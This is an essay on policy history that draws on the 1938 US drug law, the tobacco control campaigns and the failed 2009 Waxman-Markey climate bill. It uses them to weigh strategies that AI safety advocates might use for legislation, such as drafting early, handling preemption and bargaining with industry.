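*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an FDA history (Ballentine, 1981), also reports that the two sides had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the passage of a stalled bill. The deaths probably had more effect on when the law passed and what it required of new drugs than on whether Congress would pass one.

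Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 law to examine the common scholarly story that a tragedy enrages the public and the outcry forces politicians to regulate. Cavers's account already fits that story badly, because he could find only one front-page mention of the bill in five years of the New York Times, and it was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

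Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power*, gives most of the credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress. According to a review in Asterisk, the deaths got little coverage, and most of the victims were black men, whom the press largely ignored. Sympathy grew after a government report described the death of a young white girl. The review adds that the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. If so, it left that demand out of the bill it helped draft. Cavers recalled that the drafters were told to work within the existing enforcement system, and he thought a broad licensing scheme could not have passed. The deaths made a limited licensing scheme possible for new drugs.

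The FDA's allies used a similar method in 1962. Another drug bill was failing in Congress when a Senate subcommittee leaked a story to the Washington Post about Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The article appeared in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and the bill became law by October. Its main provision let the FDA judge whether drugs were effective, although thalidomide's problem was safety. A crisis can evidently help pass a prepared bill that does little to address it, but opponents can fairly object to this.

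### Disasters that changed nothing

Historians tend to choose disasters that led to laws, which makes disasters look more powerful than they are. Imagine 200 industries over ten years. Forty of them have a disaster, and eight of those get a major safety law. Of the other 160, four get one. Someone who studied only the 12 laws would find that two-thirds followed a disaster, and might expect the next disaster to produce a law because they hadn't seen the 32 disasters that didn't. A disaster still made a law eight times as likely (20% against 2.5%), so advocates in this example would be right to prepare for a disaster without relying on it to produce a law.

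Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, acknowledge this problem. They chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by new regulation, because they were studying how governments respond to a crisis, not whether they do. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant change in regulation, whereas the American acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis. They also suggest that mass shootings have had little effect, but Luca and colleagues' results show how a researcher looking for stricter laws could miss looser ones.

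An accident may also precede a law by coincidence. Suppose serious accidents in an industry happen at random, once every two years on average. A bill that spends five years in Congress then has a 92% chance (1 − e^(−2.5)) of being pending during at least one accident. If the bill passes, people will probably credit the accident, even if it passed because of a new committee chair.

Researchers also lack a neutral list of disasters to start from. The 1937 deaths became a national tragedy partly because officials publicised them, and similar deaths that nobody publicised may not appear in any study. A disaster can therefore seem to have caused a law when a well-organised campaign both made the disaster famous and got the law passed.

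The gun study avoids much of this because it counts bills after mass shootings whether or not legislators responded. But it covers only gun policy, on which the American parties have taken opposite sides for decades. AI safety has had supporters and opponents in both parties, so an AI disaster might win over more undecided legislators than a shooting does, though it might also push the parties apart.

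### Drafting early and legislating in a hurry

The 1938 law supports the advice to draft early. Congress could act within a year of the deaths because its bill had already been through years of hearings. But the clause that dealt with the cause of the deaths was new, so safety advocates could improve on this example by imagining several AI accidents and asking which clause of their bill would prevent each one. A bill that only requires companies to publish safety plans, for example, might do nothing about a company that published a bad plan and followed it.

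Cavers also regretted how his group introduced its bill. The drafters rushed it into a special session of Congress in 1933, although they did not expect it to pass there. They asked the industries for general opinions without showing them a text, which caused lasting suspicion. He later thought they should have shown a finished draft to industry and consumer groups first, since companies forced some changes afterwards that the drafters could have made at the start. Advocates with an AI bill that is unlikely to pass this year have time to show both groups a draft before introducing it.

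Opponents of regulation can also draft bills early. Lawyers for the drug and food trades wrote several rival bills in the 1930s, and Cavers's group weakened its own bill partly because it feared Congress would pass a rival one. After an AI disaster, legislators in a hurry may prefer the bill that fewer powerful groups oppose.

Laws written soon after an accident can also be bad, because investigators may still disagree about its cause and legislators may distrust the companies that understand the technology best. Yet the most rushed part of the 1938 law was arguably its most valuable. The Senate passed Copeland's separate bill on new drugs without debate, and the power Congress created that year allowed Kelsey to keep thalidomide off the market.

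Critics of the FDA think its admirers make too much of such successes. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) argues that the data reviewers had gave them no reason to suspect thalidomide was dangerous. If so, luck played a part in Kelsey's refusal. The article adds that its authors know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. The lack of a study is weak evidence that the later rules failed, because nobody can observe the harm from drugs that companies never tried to sell. But supporters of the rules should not treat the fact that a law passed as proof that it made people safer.

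Laws that pass in a crisis may also weaken once attention fades, as the banks' long campaign against the rules that followed the 2008 crash suggests. The drug laws grew stronger instead. The libertarian Independent Institute complains that the FDA gained authority in one crisis after another and now regulates products that account for a quarter of American consumer spending. Downs's point about lasting agencies may partly explain the difference, since the FDA had its own scientists and could campaign for its own powers.

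Urgency can also help opponents get a damaging clause into a bill that everyone expects to pass. In 1938 the apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any federal district court block a food or drug regulation nationwide. The Agriculture Secretary, Henry Wallace, replied that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that clause. The House passed it anyway, but negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause before the bill became law. After an AI disaster, safety advocates would find it easier to take a position like Wallace's if they had already agreed which concessions, such as preemption of state laws without strong federal rules, would make a bill worse than no bill.

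## Tobacco control against a richer industry

Cigarettes have killed far more Americans than the poisoned medicine of 1937. But smokers die one at a time, usually decades after they start, so tobacco control never had a focusing event of that kind. Advocates had to build support slowly, against companies that sometimes outspent them thirteen to one. They won many of their fights, but the main laws passed long after there was evidence of harm.

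### How the companies bought time

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey reported an association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953, the heads of the six big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. They called in John Hill, whom the historian Allan Brandt described to Bully Pulpit as probably the most powerful public relations executive in the country.

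Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* explains the plan that Hill's firm made that winter. Hill and his staff thought it shortsighted to attack individual researchers or simply promise that cigarettes were safe. They also distrusted advertising, because people knew that advertisers had something to sell but expected science to be disinterested. So they looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, including critics of statistical methods and people with other theories about the cause of cancer. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for research and publicized the doubters' views.

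The tobacco companies said publicly that the question needed more research. This was hard to dispute because almost every question needs more research, and the companies could keep saying it no matter how much evidence came in.

| Year | Finding or law |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Ochsner and DeBakey link smoking to lung cancer |
| 1950 | A leading medical journal confirms the link |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men |
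| 1965 | Congress requires warning labels on cigarette packs |
| 1975 | Minnesota requires separate smoking areas in restaurants and workplaces |
| 1988 | California voters tax cigarettes to pay for a campaign against smoking |
| 1998 | 46 states settle their lawsuits against the biggest companies |
| 2009 | Congress gives the FDA power over tobacco products |

*Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical history of bargains like the 1965 law, argues that the cigarette companies gained more from that law than they lost, though it looked like a defeat for them. In return for the warning labels, Congress preempted state and local controls on cigarette advertising. The warnings also helped the companies in court, where they could say that a smoker who sued had known the risk.

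### City councils and ballot measures

In the early 1970s smoking was so normal that the American Heart Association handed out ashtrays and packs of cigarettes at its board meetings. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach 2000) describes how a few Californian activists moved the argument from the smoker's health to the health of people nearby. The industry took this argument more seriously than the big health charities did. In 1978 its pollster called the new concern about nonsmokers "the most dangerous development" the industry had faced. Glantz helped run several of the campaigns, so the book is a participant's account, but it draws heavily on company memos that lawsuits made public.

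Berkeley's city council voted 9–0 in 1977 to require nonsmoking sections in restaurants. A similar state bill never got out of committee, so activists put the idea to California voters in 1978 as Proposition 5. Early polls showed three-to-one support. But the tobacco industry's pollster found that 71% would support the measure if it cost taxpayers $500,000, and only 41% if it cost $20 million.

Consultants for the companies then estimated that no-smoking signs in state buildings would cost $19.7 million. They had priced the signs at $27.50 each and calculated the square root of 207 million square feet as 14.4 million feet instead of 14,400. Correcting the square root alone reduced the estimate to $19,700. The activists announced the mistake at two press conferences, but few reporters could follow the arithmetic. The companies ran a radio advertisement ridiculing the lower figure, and Proposition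 5 lost.

After losing another statewide vote in 1980, the activists decided to work on one city at a time. The companies had lobbyists in the state capitol and had made campaign contributions there for years, whereas city council members listened to their neighbours. By October 1988, 158 Californian cities and counties had passed workplace smoking rules.

San Francisco's rule, passed in 1983, was the hardest to keep. The tobacco companies paid for a petition that forced a public vote on it, then campaigned as "San Franciscans Against Government Intrusion". The rule's defenders focused their campaign on the companies' money and demanded that broadcasters name the real sponsor of the advertisements. One television station did, and other news organisations took up the story. The companies lost, and their consultants later reported that this had drawn sharp attention to the money issue just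 before the vote.

In 1988, Proposition 99 raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside a fifth of the revenue for campaigns against smoking. Its supporters took the measure to voters because the industry had defeated 37 tobacco tax bills in the legislature since 1967. The companies' most effective advertisement showed a police officer warning that the tax would cause a surge in smuggling and gang crime, and support fell from 72% in August to 58% in September. Then the director of the campaign for the tax learned that the officer had a desk job and had played a killer in a Hollywood film. Television stations showed the advertisement together with the film clip, and the companies withdrew the advertisement. The industry's spokesman complained, with some justification, that the man was a real police sergeant who had taken only two small film parts.

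The square root had failed, but the film clip worked, probably because viewers could understand it in seconds. Advocates who find an error in a company's cost estimate for an AI bill will need a similarly simple way to show it.

The table compares the two sides' spending in five Californian votes between 1978 and 1998. The 1998 figures come from UCSF (1999).

| Year | Measure | Industry | Advocates | Result for advocates |
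|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Proposition 5, nonsmoking sections | $6.4 million | $0.63 million | lost, 46% to 54% |
| 1980 | Proposition 10, nonsmoking sections | $2.7 million | $0.71 million | lost, 46% to 54% |
| 1983 | San Francisco's Proposition P, workplace rules | over $1 million | about $0.13 million | won by 1,259 votes |
| 1988 | Proposition 99, 25-cent tax | $21.4 million | $1.6 million | won, 58% to 42% |
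| 1998 | Proposition 10, 50-cent tax | $29.4 million | $7 million | won |

Advocates won three of these five votes. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of spending, as in the contest model, their expected number of wins would have been about 0.7. The industry's spending advantage was also smaller in 1980, when advocates lost, than in 1988, when they won.

Five votes in one state are weak evidence, but the national record is similar. *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives* lists 42 state ballot measures on tobacco between 1988 and 2006, and the health side won 76% of them. Some of these only decided how to spend money the states already had. The health side won 14 of the 20 that dealt solely with tobacco taxes. Advocates probably chose states and wording that polled well, so a measure picked at random would do worse. Heavy industry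 spending could still defeat a measure. A $1 tax in California lost narrowly after two cigarette companies spent nearly $47 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supporters admit defeat on Prop. 29 tobacco tax* (2012). A $2 tax passed there four years later.

### The price of allies

Proposition 99 needed more signatures than the health charities could collect, so they sought help from the state's hospitals and doctors. In return, the charities allotted 45% of the new revenue to medical services. The share for education and prevention fell from 47.5% in an earlier version of the tax to 20%.

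The hospitals kept their side of the bargain, but the California Medical Association did not give the money it had promised, and its council quietly decided not to fight the tobacco industry. After the measure passed, the doctors' lobby pushed to move even more of the tax money into medical care. The health charities accepted several of these diversions as temporary compromises, and each became the starting point for the next budget. In 1993–94, tobacco tax revenue fell by 8%, while spending on anti-smoking education fell by 31%.

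Even so, the campaign seems to have worked. Adult smoking in California fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*. Smoking was also falling nationwide, so the programme didn't cause the whole drop, but *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions* attributes California's faster decline to the programme.

An AI safety group that brings in insurers or unions could face the same problem. The group would be safer with a signed agreement that states each partner's contribution and share, and a plan for the budget fights that follow a victory.

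### Preemption of local smoking rules

In 1986 Raymond Pritchard, the chairman of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, warned that the industry could lose "in bits and pieces" at the local level. The companies responded by asking state legislatures to take away cities' power to restrict smoking. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the first such law to 1985 and describes a sharp rise in the 1990s.

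*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) found that 18 states preempted local smoking restrictions in workplaces or restaurants by the end of 2001. Delaware became the first to repeal its law in 2002, and eight others followed, one of them only in part. Twelve states still had preemption at the end of 2011. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose slightly different count covers indoor workplaces, found that 11 states had it in every year from 1999 to 2021. Preemption has therefore lasted more than two decades in those states, even though cigarette companies have become deeply unpopular.

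States with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances in 2001, against 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much that chance could explain the gap. Repeals provide stronger evidence. In Illinois, only two localities passed workplace smoking laws while the state preempted them, and 27 did so afterwards. Mowery and colleagues also found less support for smoke-free places among smokers in states with preemption. They suggest that preemption deprived people of public debate over local bills and the experience of living under local laws. The causation could also run the other way, if preemption passed more easily where smokers already disliked restrictions.

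In 1994 Philip Morris tried to preempt California's local smoking laws through a ballot measure, Proposition 188. Its campaign told voters that the measure would replace a "crazy patchwork quilt" of local ordinances with one tough state law, but a company memo described the aim as statewide preemption "with accommodation for smokers". The measure would have overturned 85 local laws requiring smoke-free workplaces and 96 requiring smoke-free restaurants. Health groups persuaded the state's attorney general to mention preemption in the official summary. Their poll found that 70% of voters would oppose the measure if they knew Philip Morris was behind it. The industry raised $18.9 million, but voters rejected Proposition 188 by more than two to one.

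The same year, the legislature passed a smoke-free workplace law that preempted some local rules. Its sponsor also promised to end the "patchwork". Glantz and other activists opposed the bill because they expected the companies to weaken it and leave cities unable to do better. They were partly wrong, because the law made California's bars smoke-free in January 1998. Glantz was pleasantly surprised when he walked into one the day the ban took effect. Even with preemption, the strong state standard gave workers more protection than many cities would have. Advocates facing federal preemption of state AI laws can likewise compare the federal standard with what the states would probably pass without it.

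### The 1997 settlement and the split over immunity

In May 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and 41 states had sued by the end of 1997. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) describe how the companies, which had always fought every case, began secret talks with state attorneys general. The talks led to a proposed federal law, announced in June 1997, under which the companies would pay $368.5 billion and accept limits on marketing, and Congress would protect them from most lawsuits.

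Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the talks although colleagues begged him to stay out, according to Multinational Monitor (1998). An opponent of the deal told the magazine that health groups had agreed in October 1996 not to make one. By late 1997 the groups had formed two rival coalitions. ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association, was willing to consider some legal protection for the companies. Save Lives, Not Tobacco brought together the American Lung Association and more than 350 mostly local organisations, and rejected any protection.

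Senator John McCain's 1998 bill was tougher than the settlement. It would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack over five years, penalised companies if youth smoking did not fall, and capped their legal liability at $6.5 billion a year instead of giving them broad immunity. The bill raised the cost to the industry to $516 billion, according to The Christian Century, and the companies turned against it. They spent $40 million on advertisements calling it another case of "tax and spend", and health groups could afford almost nothing in reply.

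In the Senate, an amendment to remove the legal protections survived a vote to kill it. Some senators supported the amendment because they opposed immunity, and others because they hoped it would defeat the bill. In June 1998 McCain's side fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and Republican leaders dropped the bill.

Later that year, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the companies for $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled for a total of $36 billion. Together, the states got about two-thirds of the sum offered in 1997, and smokers kept their right to sue.

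Critics of the refusal think the movement wasted its best chance. Washington Monthly's *what were they smoking* (2001), a review of a book by the veteran campaigner Michael Pertschuk, says the states got "relatively toothless reforms" and spent most of the money on fixing potholes and closing budget gaps. The companies had lost only one case in nearly 40 years of lawsuits before the deal, so the right to sue may not have seemed worth holding out for. Congress did not pass another broad tobacco law until 2009.

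Bloch and colleagues defend the refusal to grant the industry immunity, though one of them, Michele Bloch, held a post in the Save Lives coalition and another, Richard Daynard, had represented people suing the industry. They point out that Minnesota won the release of company documents and limits on marketing without giving anything like immunity. They add that if Congress had granted immunity, other industries might have asked for the same protection.

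Nobody can say whether a united movement would have passed the original deal. Republicans in Congress waited almost three months for President Clinton's view, and he then rejected the deal as written. The companies already opposed the McCain bill when it reached the Senate, so accepting its liability cap might not have saved it. The division did clearer harm, and Bloch and colleagues, who were on the side that refused, concede that the two coalitions wasted time fighting each other. Before the talks began, the coalitions needed to agree on whether any concessions would justify giving the companies immunity, and on who could negotiate for the movement.

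### What the lawsuits revealed

Minnesota's settlement required the companies to keep 30 million internal documents open to the public. Such files changed how health officials dealt with the industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a big British tobacco company, which shows that companies knew their voluntary marketing agreements did not work. They promoted the agreements to head off binding laws and gain credibility with governments.

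That history led governments to include Article 5.3 in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which they adopted in 2003. The article requires them to protect tobacco policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

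Companies can still work through others when contact with them is limited. *Hiding in the Shadows* recounts how Philip Morris enlisted trade associations to fight a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. The company polled the public to learn which other industries would be most useful to recruit. A rich company can therefore also widen the scope of conflict, which Schattschneider saw as the weaker side's tactic.

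Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, while its main American rivals opposed it. The law let the agency set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, but not ban cigarettes. Rivals complained that advertising limits would protect Philip Morris, the market leader, by making it harder for smaller brands to win customers. Supporters could reply that the FDA had finally gained real powers over the industry. The company's endorsement was weak evidence that the law was strict, though it did not show that the law was bad.

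Companies kept trying to influence the evidence that regulators used. Hemmerich and co-authors, whose study Tran and colleagues summarise, found that opponents of FDA tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Peer review is a less useful test for AI, where commenters of every type cite papers that have not yet been reviewed, but officials can still ask who paid for a study.

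### What carries over to AI

Tobacco campaigners faced a single product, and researchers could count its victims. Bloch and colleagues estimated that 440,000 Americans a year died early from smoking. AI is many products, and the worst harms that safety advocates fear have not happened. A legislator who doubts a forecast about future AI may be making a reasonable judgement, but denying in 1970 that smoking caused cancer meant ignoring strong data.

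For the same reason, a call for more research on AI is not necessarily a delaying tactic. Safety advocates also call for it. A company shows good faith more clearly when it publishes its own test results and says in advance which findings would justify a rule. Technology companies have also used the older argument that the evidence is too weak. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube made it in a 2026 court case over addictive design.

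AI companies can plausibly claim that at least the strictest rules would help China overtake the United States, an argument cigarette makers couldn't make against smoke-free restaurants. The public is also harder to win over. Smokers made up only about 20% of California's electorate in 1987. Many more people now use AI, and they would notice if a rule took away a product they liked.

City ordinances are a poor model for rules on training AI, because one town's rule would affect a product sold everywhere. Cities can still regulate how their own police or schools use AI. States are the closer equivalent for rules on developers, and some allow ballot measures, which would let advocates bypass a hostile legislature.

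In 1988, broadcasting rules gave supporters of California's Proposition 99 about $1.5 million of free airtime to answer the tobacco companies' advertisements, almost as much as the supporters spent in total. That help is no longer available, so AI safety groups would have to raise the money or rely on news coverage. Exposing who pays for the opposing campaign costs much less, and it helped to save San Francisco's smoking ordinance. But it works best against an industry that people distrust, and safety groups with a few rich donors would face the same questions about their own funding.

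Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty would be difficult to copy for AI because governments need technical information that only AI companies have, and some of those companies support binding rules. Publishing records of meetings with the companies would be easier. Governments could also refuse to delay a law because of a voluntary safety pledge, since tobacco companies used such pledges to delay regulation.

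The biggest difference between tobacco control and AI safety may be time. San Francisco's ordinance came 33 years after the 1950 article, and the FDA law came 59 years after it. Tobacco campaigners had time to lose two statewide votes, spend years lobbying city councils and then try again. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years have less time to learn from defeats, so they would have to pursue state laws, federal laws and lawsuits at the same time.

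## Climate policy and the cost of a failed coalition

American climate campaigners negotiated a bill with some of the companies it would regulate, a strategy that AI safety groups may find tempting. The House passed the bill in 2009, but it died in the Senate a year later. People who worked on it still disagree about whether the deal with the companies was a mistake.

### What the climate lobbies spent

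In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and used the share of matching reports to estimate how much each sector spent on climate lobbying. The estimated total from 2000 to 2016 was over $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending.

| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000–2016 | Share of total |
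|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | $554 million | 26% |
| Fossil fuels | $370 million | 18% |
| Transport | $252 million | 12% |
| Environmental groups | roughly $60 million | 3% |
| 231 small categories that fit no larger sector | $628 million | 30% |

Utilities, fossil fuel and transport companies, and general business lobbies together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about 10 to 1. That is not the ratio of opponents' spending to supporters', because companies in the same sector took different sides. Utilities with a lot of gas-fired generation lobbied for the 2009 bill, while those that burned mostly coal lobbied against it.

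Spending rose and fell with the chance that a climate law would pass. It was $92.5 million in the 2005–06 Congress, $715.5 million in 2009–10, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, and $153.8 million in 2015–16. AI companies' current budgets may therefore be a poor guide to what they would spend against a strict bill that looked likely to pass.

### The alliance behind Waxman-Markey

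Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to the limit. A company that can cut its pollution cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, with support from a Republican president, and it cut pollution at a lower cost than expected.

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how environmentalists tried to repeat that success. In January 2007, more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several big environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They expected business support to bring Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. USCAP published a detailed blueprint in January 2009, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced a cap-and-trade bill that spring. The bill would have cut emissions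 to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. To reduce opposition, it gave away about 60% of the permits over the life of the policy.

The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, so the bill would have failed if those eight had voted with their party.

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Over the summer, protesters from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at public meetings. The Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the talks in November, but Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010, and Graham withdrew in April. That month, a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill made it harder to grant the concessions to oil-state senators that were part of the Senate compromise. Senate leaders gave up in July without holding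 a vote.

USCAP constrained its environmental members more than its corporate ones. A company could help write the bill and also pay a trade association to fight it. Brulle cites Jacob Grumbach's finding that some firms belonged both to USCAP and to a coal industry coalition that opposed climate legislation. Grumbach saw their support as a hedge in case a law passed anyway, and noted that USCAP's companies stopped lobbying for climate legislation once a law no longer seemed likely. The environmental groups could not hedge in this way, because campaigning for a tougher bill would have made the deal collapse, so they kept making concessions on free permits.

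AI safety groups could reduce this problem by asking a developer, before negotiating with it, to publicly oppose its own trade associations if they attack the bill.

### How much lobbying lowered the bill's chances

In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how corporate lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill. Lobbying records don't show which companies would have gained from the bill, and companies' own statements may be misleading. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that he and Rode used betting and share prices instead.

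From May 2009 to the end of 2010, the betting site Intrade ran a contract that paid out if cap and trade became US law by the end of 2010. If the payout is $1, a price of 40 cents means that bettors put the chance at about 40%. The researchers compared changes in this price with each company's share price:

share return = *γ* × (change in the bill's probability) + normal market movement + error.

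Suppose the bill's probability of passing rises from 40% to 50%, and an oil company's shares return 0.3% less than expected given the market's movement. Then *γ* is −0.03, so the company would be worth about 3% less if the bill were certain to pass than if it had no chance. Many such observations give an estimate of *γ* for each firm, which is negative for firms that would lose from the bill and positive for firms that would gain.

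Meng and Rode then compared these gains and losses with what each firm spent on lobbying. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers and General Electric among the winners. The two groups spent similar sums, but the losers' lobbying seemed more effective. Meng and Rode put this result into a model in which companies lobby for their own benefit, and calculated that lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% (Fernandez, 2019, *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*). Earlier research had valued the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, and 13% of that is about $60 billion.

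The method assumes that changes in the betting price match changes in investors' beliefs. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (Meng, 2014), an earlier paper using the same market, reports that only 143 people traded the contract, for a total of $190,000, and that one buyer took 38% of the contracts. The results changed little when Meng used only busy trading days or left out days when the largest traders were active.

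The method also assumes that, after accounting for normal market movements, the betting price did not move with the prospects of other climate policies. Meng found some evidence that investors were reacting to this particular bill. The bill offered free permits to manufacturers in industries that spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy, and firms just above that threshold did about 6% better than firms just below it.

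The 13-point figure is less certain than the estimates of who would win and lose. In the 2014 paper, Meng found no significant difference between the returns to lobbying for winners and for losers. If the two groups had been equally effective, their similar spending would have roughly cancelled out. The 2019 result also comes from a model of lobbying rather than observed changes in senators' positions. It is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy has a strong advantage, but they also found few consistent effects of lobbying money. Even if the estimate is right, without corporate lobbying the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing.

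Meng and Rode suggest that future climate bills should direct free permits to the companies most likely to oppose them. Similarly, an AI bill could set later compliance deadlines for the firms that would lose the most. Meng and Rode acknowledge that such concessions could be unpopular, and Skocpol thinks that deals of this kind contributed to the coalition's failure.

### Whether advocates bargained with the wrong people

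Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which went through the same Congress and became law in March 2010. The health campaigners had also made deals with industry. But they had a second organisation, Health Care for America Now, which linked unions and community groups in dozens of states and spent $47 million over two years. It campaigned for a government-run insurance option that went further than many Democrats wanted. When the option proved unachievable, the group dropped the demand and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill.

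Climate donors spent more, but much of the money went to expert staff and television. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had about $80 million to $100 million a year, and a second campaign, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. Clean Energy Works promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" without explaining how the bill would help a particular family. Opponents claimed the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

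After the Massachusetts election put both bills in danger, local groups in the health network urged their representatives to pass the health bill. The climate bill had no comparable network. Skocpol concludes that bargaining with business is still necessary but can't succeed without a broad movement pressing politicians from outside Washington.

Skocpol's own chronology weakens the comparison, because it suggests that the network that saved health reform might not have saved cap and trade. The Senate had already passed the health bill on Christmas Eve 2009, when Democrats still had 60 votes. After losing the Massachusetts seat, they could finish it with simple majorities. The climate bill had never passed the Senate, so it still needed 60 votes, and some Democrats were never going to vote for it.

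Other explanations for the failure put less blame on the strategy. Many environmentalists told Skocpol that the recession had made the bill impossible. Skocpol answers that the House passed it during the recession, and that health reform survived the same economy. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argues that the bill would have passed if the Senate had no filibuster or the recession had come at another time, and that people would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

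Environmentalists also complained that Obama had failed to lead. Skocpol heard almost the same complaint from health campaigners, who won. Obama's chief of staff had asked the climate campaigners to "get me some Republicans", and Skocpol doubts that the president could have found any.

The parties had been moving apart on the environment for twenty years. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes, and the gap between the average Democratic and Republican scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Senator John McCain had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, and USCAP was counting on him, but by 2007 his score was lower than his party leaders' scores.

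Skocpol uses this polarisation to show that USCAP misjudged what business allies could deliver. The same polarisation also makes her alternative harder to test, because a movement of mostly liberal groups would have struggled to win over Republican senators too. Her advice is more convincing as a plan for the next time one party has enough votes to act alone, when organised supporters can stop wavering members from giving up. The evidence that USCAP's strategy could never have worked is weaker, since it won the votes of eight House Republicans when the bill needed them.

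The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. Half a health reform still helps people, but he argued that a weak climate law might not, because warming has to be stopped in time and it was too late for small steps. AI safety advocates face the same choice if they think dangerous systems are close. A modest law could create an agency to build on, or it could use up the political will for a stronger law.

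### Why scientific agreement did not settle the politics

In early 2007 the United Nations climate panel reported that warming was "unequivocal", and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming had risen from 26% in 2004 to 41%. Public concern then fell sharply, starting before the recession.

Skocpol traces the decline partly to a campaign against the science that had started much earlier. Of 141 books sceptical of environmentalism published between 1972 and 2005, 130 had links to conservative think tanks. Like the tobacco companies, the think tanks didn't need to win the scientific argument, since doubt was enough to justify waiting. According to research by Frederick Mayer that Skocpol cites, Fox News switched within a day in February 2007 from reporting the panel's findings straightforwardly to presenting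 climate science as a hoax. Republicans' doubts rose steeply over the next year or so. The timing suggests the coverage mattered, but Republican candidates were attacking climate policy in the same months, and viewers may have followed them.

Robert Brulle and two colleagues combined many polls into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and tested what changed it. Statements and votes by politicians had the largest effect. Democrats' warnings raised concern, and Republicans' opposition lowered it. Science news and extreme weather had no significant effect. The influence of politicians helps to explain why the consensus messages in the 27-country experiment hardly changed support for public action, since voters who hear that scientists agree also hear whether their own party does.

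Brulle estimated that opponents of climate action had spent considerably less over the decades than the environmental movement, so total spending doesn't explain the opponents' success. They spent their money on politics and public debate, while environmentalists spent most of theirs on developing solutions.

People who agree on the science can also disagree about policy. A coal miner can accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still oppose a bill that would close the mine. Likewise, if AI researchers agreed about the dangers, legislators would still have to decide how much delay or expense to accept, and companies would still argue about who should bear it.

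### What happens to climate laws after they pass

While Congress failed to act, many states passed laws requiring utilities to get more of their electricity from renewable sources. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes follows such laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. Stokes argues that nobody can fully predict what a complicated energy law will do, so opponents sometimes let one pass without much resistance. Once they see what it costs them, they return to weaken it through the legislature, the regulators, the courts and elections.

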